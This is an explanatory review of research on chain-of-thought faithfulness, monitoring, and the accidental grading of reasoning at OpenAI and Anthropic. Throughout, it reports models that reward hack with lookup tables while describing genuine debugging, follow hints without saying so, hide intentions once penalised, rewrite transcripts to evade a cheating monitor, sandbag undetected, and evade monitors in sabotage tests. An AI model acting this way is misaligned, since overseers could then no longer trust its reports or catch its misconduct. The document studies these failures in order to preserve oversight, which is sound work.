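A reader sees the same text from both models. Model A's answer depends on its steps, but Model B's answer is practically fixed at 86 after the first step, so the rest of its chain has little effect on it.

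The score also rises when a model reaches its decision later. If model A's probability stayed at 0.05 until the last step, its score would be 0.59, even if the first three steps were filler.

The second score, *sufficiency*, measures whether the chain would lead someone else to an answer. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and show the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if both answers agree and 0 if they don't. For example, "9 + 7 = 16, write 6 and carry 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8" passes, but "Add the units, carry, then add the tens" fails because without the question the model has no numbers to add. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient, since a chain can pass without containing every necessary step.

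Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks improved accuracy, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On a task that involves rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model got better while its reasoning chains shrank to vague plans with no intermediate grids.

This is probably because the model could do many of these tasks without a chain of thought. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about 5 points better when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer immediately than when they trained it with reasoning. Where either score had ended high, training with reasoning was ahead by 18 points. A reward for answers does nothing to preserve useful steps on a task that doesn't need them. This may also be why outcome training in Anthropic's experiment made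 the model mention hints more often, but only up to a plateau.

### Demonstrations and added rewards

A few demonstrations before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini explain solutions as if to a student. They fine-tuned the model on the explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The approximate scores at the end were:

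| Demonstrations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The explanations contained methods that the small model rarely found by itself, so this remedy needs a stronger model to write the explanations.

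The other remedy, which needs no demonstrations, adds one of the two scores to the reward for a right answer, with equal weight. Rewarding either score raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could have gamed the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also scored the chains after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. A model could also raise its causal importance score by delaying its decision, which that check doesn't address.

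*Drop the Act* (2026) filters out attempts in which the model keeps reasoning for show after it has committed to an answer. It detects that commitment with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and whose parameters stay fixed while the model trains. This performative reasoning fell by between 11% and 100% across four subject areas. In a matched comparison on a programming test, simply rewarding brevity instead made the reasoning more performative.

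Improving one measure of faithfulness doesn't necessarily improve the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained models on one measure at a time, including the filler, paraphrase and added-mistake tests that Lanham and colleagues used. The measure used in training usually improved, more reliably with preference training than with supervised fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on the filler test, for example, didn't reliably improve results on the paraphrase or added-mistake tests. A higher score on one test is therefore weak evidence that the chain has become more faithful in general.

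### Blocking the route around the chain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change what the model learns from it. When a transformer writes its answer, it can draw on the chain of thought or go straight back to the prompt. A hint that travels by the direct route can change the answer without appearing in the chain. The researchers tried four ways of discouraging this route. The model writes its attempts and earns its rewards as usual, and only the calculation of the update changes:

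- The *update mask* stops the answer's tokens from drawing on the prompt while the update is calculated.
- The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation intact but stops training from strengthening the direct links between answer and prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the chain's tokens contribute directly to the change in the parameters.
- *FACT* distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in the way that does most damage, then trains the model to cope with the distortion.

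To measure the effect, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token. If the sensitivities add up to 3 for the prompt, 6 for the chain and 1 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 0.3 and the chain's is 0.6. Training should lower the prompt's share and raise the chain's.

Jia and colleagues checked these shares on two models that had followed a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%, and the shares ranked the two correctly. Another measure, which hides the chain and records how far the answer's probabilities move, ranked them in the wrong order. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

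In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint that was right three quarters of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to copy the hint even when it was wrong, and the model seldom mentioned doing so. All four changes made it mention the hint much more often. CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the hint was wrong, so it relied on the hint less.

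In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired programs and earned reward for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. With every method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the model almost never showed the lookup table in its chain of thought and described genuine debugging instead. With the other three methods, it showed the cheating there far more often.

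The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy, and its model followed wrong hints about as often. But around 90% of its chains of thought that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly, while the rate under ordinary training declined. This is the best evidence that the habit of reflecting hints in the reasoning carries over to situations the training didn't include. The experiment didn't test the two masks because the computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length.

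This training makes the answer depend on the written reasoning, without rewarding the model for mentioning anything. The model mentions the hint because the hint has to reach the answer through the text. Dependence isn't enough for faithfulness, though, because hidden influences can also act through the reasoning, such as the patient's sex in the thyroid diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. Blocking the direct route from prompt to answer would not remove those influences.

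### Counterfactual Simulation Training

A reader who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict what it would do if the question changed. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train on this idea. Their method has five steps:

1. Make a pair of inputs, such as a question with a cue (a user's opinion, say, or a leaked answer) and the same question without it.
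2. Have the model reason about and answer both.
3. Show another model, the *simulator*, the question with the cue, along with the chain and answer it produced. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the chain to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten tries to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
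5. Train the model towards the faithful chains and away from the unfaithful ones.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -R\,\log p_\theta(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\,\log\big(1 - p_\theta(r^-, y^- \mid x) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here $r^+$ and $y^+$ are a faithful chain and its answer, $r^-$ and $y^-$ are an unfaithful chain and its answer, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second penalises text in proportion to how readily the model would write it. With $R$ = 1, a token from an unfaithful chain adds 0.92 if its probability is 0.9, and 0.04 if its probability is 0.1. (A whole chain has a probability close to zero anyway, so the second term only has an effect if training applies it token by token.)

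The weight $R$ depends on a second simulator, which sees the answer but not the chain. $R$ is 5 if exactly one of the two simulators predicts correctly, because the chain has then either helped or misled the simulator that saw it.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Without her opinion, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b says yes. With it, the model says no. Before training, its chain justified this by calling the matter minor. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. (Hase and Potts say that the earlier chain didn't mention the user's opinion. The chain they print does mention it, but gives a different reason for the answer, which is why a count of mentions alone would have missed the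 problem.)

#### Large gains on cues, small gains elsewhere

On MMLU questions with cues, the method raised gpt-oss-120b's *G-mean* by 35 points. This measure is the square root of the g-mean² score in OpenAI's monitorability tests, though the abstract calls the gain accuracy points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the chains of thought. The model's own accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points.

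Asking the model to be honest was much less effective than training it. The best of four prompts, which described the test to Qwen3-235B, gained 11 points, while training gained 36. Reinforcement learning without rewritten chains took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, compared with two hours when the model rewrote its chains. It also did worse on unfamiliar cues (67% against 81%) and lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length about the same.

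The results were much weaker on general counterfactuals, in which a model writes a related question, for example by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the simulator also improved without access to the chain, which means the model's answers had become more predictable but its chains had not become more informative. There was no gain on MMLU.

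Hase and Potts suggest that the model can't tell what it needs to explain. They tested this by moving the cue to the question that the model doesn't see when it writes the chain. The model then had to guess which cue to discuss, and it often guessed wrong. A chain can't cover every way a question might change, so training for predictability works best when the influences that matter are known in advance.

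The method also failed on dissuading cues, which argue against an option, such as a program comment that marks one choice as incorrect and says not to show it to the model. These cues changed Qwen3-235B's answer 18% of the time, nearly as often as persuading cues did (22%). But training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57% for dissuading cues, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. The model didn't generalize to new questions even though it had trained on the same four dissuading cues and fitted its training examples perfectly. Hase and Potts link this to language models' known trouble with negation, but don't have a full explanation.

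This method rewards the model when its chain matches its observed behaviour, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. But the chain can help the simulator only when the answer alone would mislead it, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the answer. Giving those examples extra weight therefore trains the model to follow cues as well as to report them. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that influence.

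### Teaching a model to mention the cue

An earlier method, *verbalization fine-tuning*, trains the model to say when a cue has affected its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected cases in which Llama 3.1 8B switched to a hinted wrong answer without saying why. They had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning Llama had written without the hint to say that the hint had changed the conclusion, then fine-tuned Llama on the edited reasoning. For cases where the hint had made no difference, they trained Llama on its original reasoning, with no mention of the hint.

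The fine-tuning covered two kinds of cue. Reinforcement learning followed, with seven kinds of cue and a deliberately faulty reward that paid for the hinted wrong answer. The main result is the share of all answers that follow a cue without saying so:

$$\text{undetected share} = (1 - \text{mention rate}) \times \text{share of answers the cue changes}$$

On the five kinds of cue that the fine-tuning had left out, the results after reinforcement learning were:

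| Preparation | Mention rate (%) | Undetected share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 88 |
| Training to ignore cues | 1 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94 | 6 |

All three models followed the cues more than 99% of the time by the end, so the fine-tuning exposed the bad behaviour but didn't prevent it. Training a model to ignore cues worked well at first, cutting the influence of unfamiliar cues from 10% to 2.5%. But under the faulty reward, the model soon learned to follow cues again, and by then it had learned not to mention them.

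Fine-tuning raised the mention rate from 8% to 43%. The rate more than doubled again during reinforcement learning, although the reward depended only on the answer. Turpin and colleagues think that the fine-tuned model already tended to discuss the cue before giving the hinted answer, so rewarding the answer also reinforced the discussion. When they left three kinds of cue out of the reinforcement learning, the undetected share for those cues was 15%, compared with 63% without the fine-tuning.

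The mentions of the hint became less useful as training went on. Early in training, the model often named both the hinted option and the one its own analysis favoured. Later, it mostly just noted that there was a hint, and the judge still counted this as a mention. In Hase and Potts's comparison with gpt-oss-120b, verbalization fine-tuning raised the G-mean by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27. Most of the rise in mentions happened under Turpin and colleagues' faulty reward, which this comparison didn't use.

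### Confessions after the answer

In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that asks a model for a separate report and leaves its chain of thought alone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a model such as GPT-5 Thinking first answers as usual and is then asked for a *confession*. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit requirements the answer should have met, analyses how well the answer met them, and reports what it was unsure about.

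OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty. If a model cheats on a programming task and then admits it, the answer may still earn its usual reward, and the admission earns a separate one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, honest confessions are rewarded even when the original answer was deceptive. The model therefore gains nothing by defending a deceptive answer in its confession, as long as the grader can tell whether the confession is true.

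*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports a test for invented facts in which the model made something up and admitted it 39.2% of the time, made something up without admitting it 2.9% of the time, and confessed to an invention that hadn't happened 11% of the time. If these are shares of all answers, the model admitted 93% of its inventions, but about 22% of its confessions were false. The article also notes that a model won't confess to something it doesn't recognize as wrong.

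A confession can reveal misbehaviour that the chain of thought leaves out. But because it comes after the answer, it may accurately report that the model broke a rule without describing how the model reached the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also raises the concern that training for confessions changes the parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. Its method puts the honest reporting in a small set of extra parameters and switches them off while the model produces its main answer.

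### Admitting to a cue that the model did not use

All these methods could teach a model to admit too much. Suppose a cue appears in 100 questions and changes the answer to 20 of them:

| Model | Correct admissions (of 20) | False admissions (of 80) | Undetected share (%) | G-mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions the cue | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Mentions it every time | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually reports correctly | 16 | 8 | 4 | 85 |

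The model that attributes its answer to the cue every time has the lowest undetected share, even though readers can't tell from its chains which answers the cue changed. Its G-mean, by contrast, is zero.

Turpin and colleagues checked for this problem. Before reinforcement learning, their fine-tuned model correctly left unfamiliar cues out of its explanation in 97% of the cases where the cue had made no difference. The average of this rate and the mention rate, which would be 50% for guessing, was 68% before reinforcement learning. It peaked at 77%, then fell to 57% as the model began to cite the cue as an influence in almost every explanation. By then the cue did change almost every answer, so these statements were mostly true, but the same habit would be misleading where cues seldom change the answer.

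The fine-tuned model also made odd remarks on questions with no cue. In one, it wrote that it was biased towards the first options it had considered. Turpin and colleagues couldn't say whether the model had invented this bias or was reporting a real one.

Counterfactual Simulation Training directly penalises false admissions. If the chain of thought attributes the answer to a cue that made no difference, the simulator will wrongly predict that the answer changes without the cue. Researchers can test this prediction because they inserted the cue and can remove it. They can't run the same test on a confession about a hidden goal, because there is no matching cue to remove.

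*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows how convincing a false confession can be. The researchers gave some models hidden quirks, trained student models on their outputs, and asked the students to confess. A control student, trained by a harmless teacher with no quirk, still gave a specific and sinister-sounding confession about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details largely followed the wording of the question.

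## The case for and against grading the reasoning itself

*Grading the reasoning* means letting the text of a model's chain of thought affect its reward, as process reward models and Counterfactual Simulation Training both do. The grader could be a step scorer, a language model that reads the whole attempt, or a program that was supposed to receive only the answer. Some AI safety researchers think developers should avoid grading the reasoning, because people also read the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing and why.

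The argument against it has three premises:

- If the reward depends on the reasoning text, training changes that text.
- The text can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.
- A grader can judge only what it can see.

If all three hold, training can remove the written signs of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. An innocent-looking chain of thought is then weaker evidence that the model behaved well. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning can teach it to hide them while still misbehaving.

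Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 programming tasks and admits it in its chain of thought in 8 of those 10 cases. Of the 92 chains with no admission, 2 (2.2%) come from tasks where the model cheated. Trainers then penalise admissions, and the model cheats just as often but admits it only once. Now 9 of the 99 chains with no admission (9.1%) come from tasks where it cheated. Someone who only counted admissions would see them fall from 8 to 1 and might conclude that the model had improved.

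Grading could still be worthwhile if it also made the model cheat less. If the model admits only one case of cheating in ten, a reader will miss no more cheating than before as long as the model cheats on at most 2.2 tasks in 100. But trainers who have only the graded text can't tell whether cheating has fallen that far, because they can't count the cases the model hides.

### Algebra and stated intentions

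Training a model's written reasoning is more likely to change its behaviour when the reasoning is a calculation than when it is a statement of intent. When a model adds 29 and 57, the digits it writes later depend on the carried 1, so training it to write the carry correctly also tends to make it add correctly. The code a model writes depends much less on a sentence such as "I'll hard-code the expected outputs". The model can write the same lookup table without that sentence, as happened in the program-repair experiment by Jia, Benton and Easley.

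Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026; "CoT" is short for chain of thought). It expects such training mainly to change how readily a model writes down thoughts it doesn't need to write, and to have much less effect on the model's ability to do difficult reasoning without writing it down. On this view, a short remark about a motive would disappear from the chain well before a long plan did.

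Process supervision is meant to improve the algebra, but it grades the same text in which a model might mention a leaked answer. A scorer trained on mathematical solutions could give "the metadata says 86" a low score because it isn't a mathematical step. Training would then unintentionally make such admissions rarer. The risk is small for a model that has nothing to admit and greater for an agent that can cheat.

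This creates a conflict between two safety arguments. Uesato and colleagues favoured process supervision because it rewards acceptable methods instead of results. That works well when the steps are actions, such as what an assistant tells a user. But a chain of thought also contains remarks about those actions, and scoring the whole chain puts training pressure on both the actions and the remarks.

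### Graders with other evidence

The premise that graders judge only what they can see is weaker when they have evidence from outside the chain of thought. Counterfactual Simulation Training checks the chain against how the model answered without the cue, so the model can't earn a good grade through better wording alone. Confessions avoid the problem by leaving the chain ungraded.

A grader that has only a transcript is much easier to evade. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of this. The company uses a monitor to detect cheating during reinforcement learning. For the test, Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to detect.

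A single rewrite lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for it to be treated as a severe issue. Anthropic then gave the model up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and showed it the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the kinds of cheating tested fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic calls this repeated test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Training against the monitor would also give a model repeated feedback, but only as a score, without the monitor's reasons.

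Developers can act on what a monitor finds without using it as a reward. In the procedure Anthropic describes, when monitoring reveals a problem, staff look for the cause and build a simple test that reproduces it. They then train on data that differs from both the test and the original case, much as researchers keep test questions out of training data, and never reward the model for passing the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly, because people decide what to fix after seeing them.

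### OpenAI's accidental grading

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have graded reasoning by accident, which gives researchers some evidence about full-scale commercial models. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its language-model graders had been able to read the chains of thought of models in training. It discovered this after building an automatic detector for such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

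OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little damage. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that saw the chain agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed when their instructions differed slightly.
- The monitorability score that Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
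- In separate experiments, OpenAI put various amounts of pressure on the chain, and certain properties of the text did not change. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models did.

OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft before publication and added information the reviewers asked for. Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

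#### What the checks could miss

The evidence rules out a large effect on monitorability, but a small or specialised one could have gone undetected. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because they are worded differently, a further 1% of disagreement caused by access to the reasoning would be hard to detect. Redwood suggests a more sensitive measure: the average difference in reward between graders with and without access, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

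The review describes a case that all the published checks could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those. The attempts in question would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.0015\%$$

of the total, or about 15 in a million. (The review prints a figure ten times as large.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish and otherwise reason exactly as before, so its monitorability score wouldn't change.

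Whether so little pressure could have such an effect depends on the scale of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have used ten trillion tokens, 0.0015% of which is 150 million. If the chain swayed the grader in 1% of the affected attempts instead, the total would be 1.5 billion. Redwood thinks that even a tiny fraction of this training could exceed the amount used in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines. It accepts that OpenAI's own experiments were large enough for the properties they measured, such as how confident the chain sounds, but rare mentions of bad motives might change after much less training.

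Redwood considers this outcome unlikely, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's staff also thought the example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Even if it happened, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was carrying it out. The main loss would be early evidence of the model's bad motives, and later models trained on its outputs might also leave such motives out of their reasoning.

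A reader's verdict also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood found the case reasonable if the undisclosed details support it, but not at all convincing to someone who assumes the company chose its evidence to reassure people.

### Anthropic's larger exposures

Anthropic's mistakes affected a larger share of training. Its April 2026 risk update states that a technical error let the programs that calculate rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the update gives no percentage for them. (Redwood's review of the OpenAI case applies the 8% to all three models.)

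Anthropic published new estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7 |

These figures count only episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%. They may still be too low, because Anthropic says it found more such leaks after believing that almost all of them were fixed.

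According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful. The damage appeared in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview had by far the highest exposure of the models in the table, so the result fits the idea that more grading does more harm. But it was also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at keeping secrets regardless of what its training rewarded. We can't separate these explanations without a second training run that hid the reasoning from the grader.

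Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the model's reasoning as generally readable and a good guide to its actions. It also reports a few training episodes in which the model's activations suggested that it was considering how a grader would score its work. In one, it appeared to be working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. None of this was in the written reasoning. Opponents of grading the reasoning would expect such omissions, but these episodes don't show that exposure caused them, since models also leave out important influences when nobody has graded their reasoning.

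#### How hard the errors were to find

Redwood counts the 8% error as the third such incident at Anthropic. In one earlier incident, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed because the company had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. In the other, a bug exposed under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

Redwood thinks that someone could have found the largest error in a few hours by reading the exact inputs to the reward calculation for 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only 1%. A better check for rare errors is to change only the chain in many episodes and see whether the reward changes. This also shows whether a reward program that receives the chain uses it.

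Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood wrote about Anthropic's errors and praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of training.

### Pressure that never touches a grader

A developer can keep the chain of thought away from every grader and still change what the model writes in it. The simplest example is a length penalty, which saves computation by subtracting a little reward for every token. The program that applies the penalty only has to count tokens. But a sentence such as "the note gives 86, so I'll use that" uses tokens and isn't needed to produce the answer, so training can easily remove it.

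GRPO can turn even a tiny penalty into strong pressure. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are right, four with 1,000 tokens and four with 2,000, and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.005. GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Without the penalty, the model would have learned nothing from this group. A grader that scores some wordings of the chain very slightly higher than others could have the same effect whenever the attempts are otherwise equal.

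Fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models can pass on their habits. If an earlier model learned to leave something out of its chain of thought, a new model trained on its outputs can learn the same omission, even if the developer has since fixed the original error. Redwood's review raises this concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains new models this way.

Filtering such data adds further pressure. According to Anthropic's April update, filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the fine-tuning data that came from earlier models. In the example of the model that cheats on 10 tasks in 100 and admits 8, a filter that removes every admission leaves 92 attempts, 2 of which contain hidden cheating. The new model is trained on less cheating than the old one produced, which is a benefit, but all the cheating left in its training data is hidden.

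Rewards on the final answer can also change the reasoning, an effect researchers call *spillover*. The same parameters produce both texts, so a model that learns to sound confident and inoffensive in its answers may start to reason in the same style. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that spillover matters more at Anthropic than the accidental exposures. He guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because they don't distinguish sharply between the thinking space and the answer. In his view, they sometimes reason in the answer, so training on the answer affects that reasoning too.

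Redwood therefore warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on direct grading. The small share of attempts whose reasoning was accidentally graded may have affected OpenAI's models less than spillover or inherited habits did. Counting the episodes in which graders saw the reasoning doesn't capture either of these effects, and hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't remove them.

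### What developers do now

Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read its models' reasoning or activations, apart from the filtered data and the accidental exposures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. During the pause, it built a new monitor for training, designed to give models no incentive to evade it.

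OpenAI now has its automatic detector for exposed reasoning and describes keeping the chain of thought monitorable as a core research goal. In March 2026, OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack, and says it holds for most output lengths.

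Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain. It is also better at *controlling* the chain, or shaping its reasoning text on request. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the score for this rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

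These tests show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that a model has to write out work that takes many sequential steps.

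OpenAI's overview doesn't identify a cause for the decline. Possibilities include indirect pressure and greater ability, since a more capable model can do more before it has to write anything down. Forkast reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, a design that runs the text through the same layers several times before producing the next token. That would give the model more consecutive steps of unwritten computation, which a ban on grading the chain wouldn't prevent. OpenAI says it is still investigating and that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.
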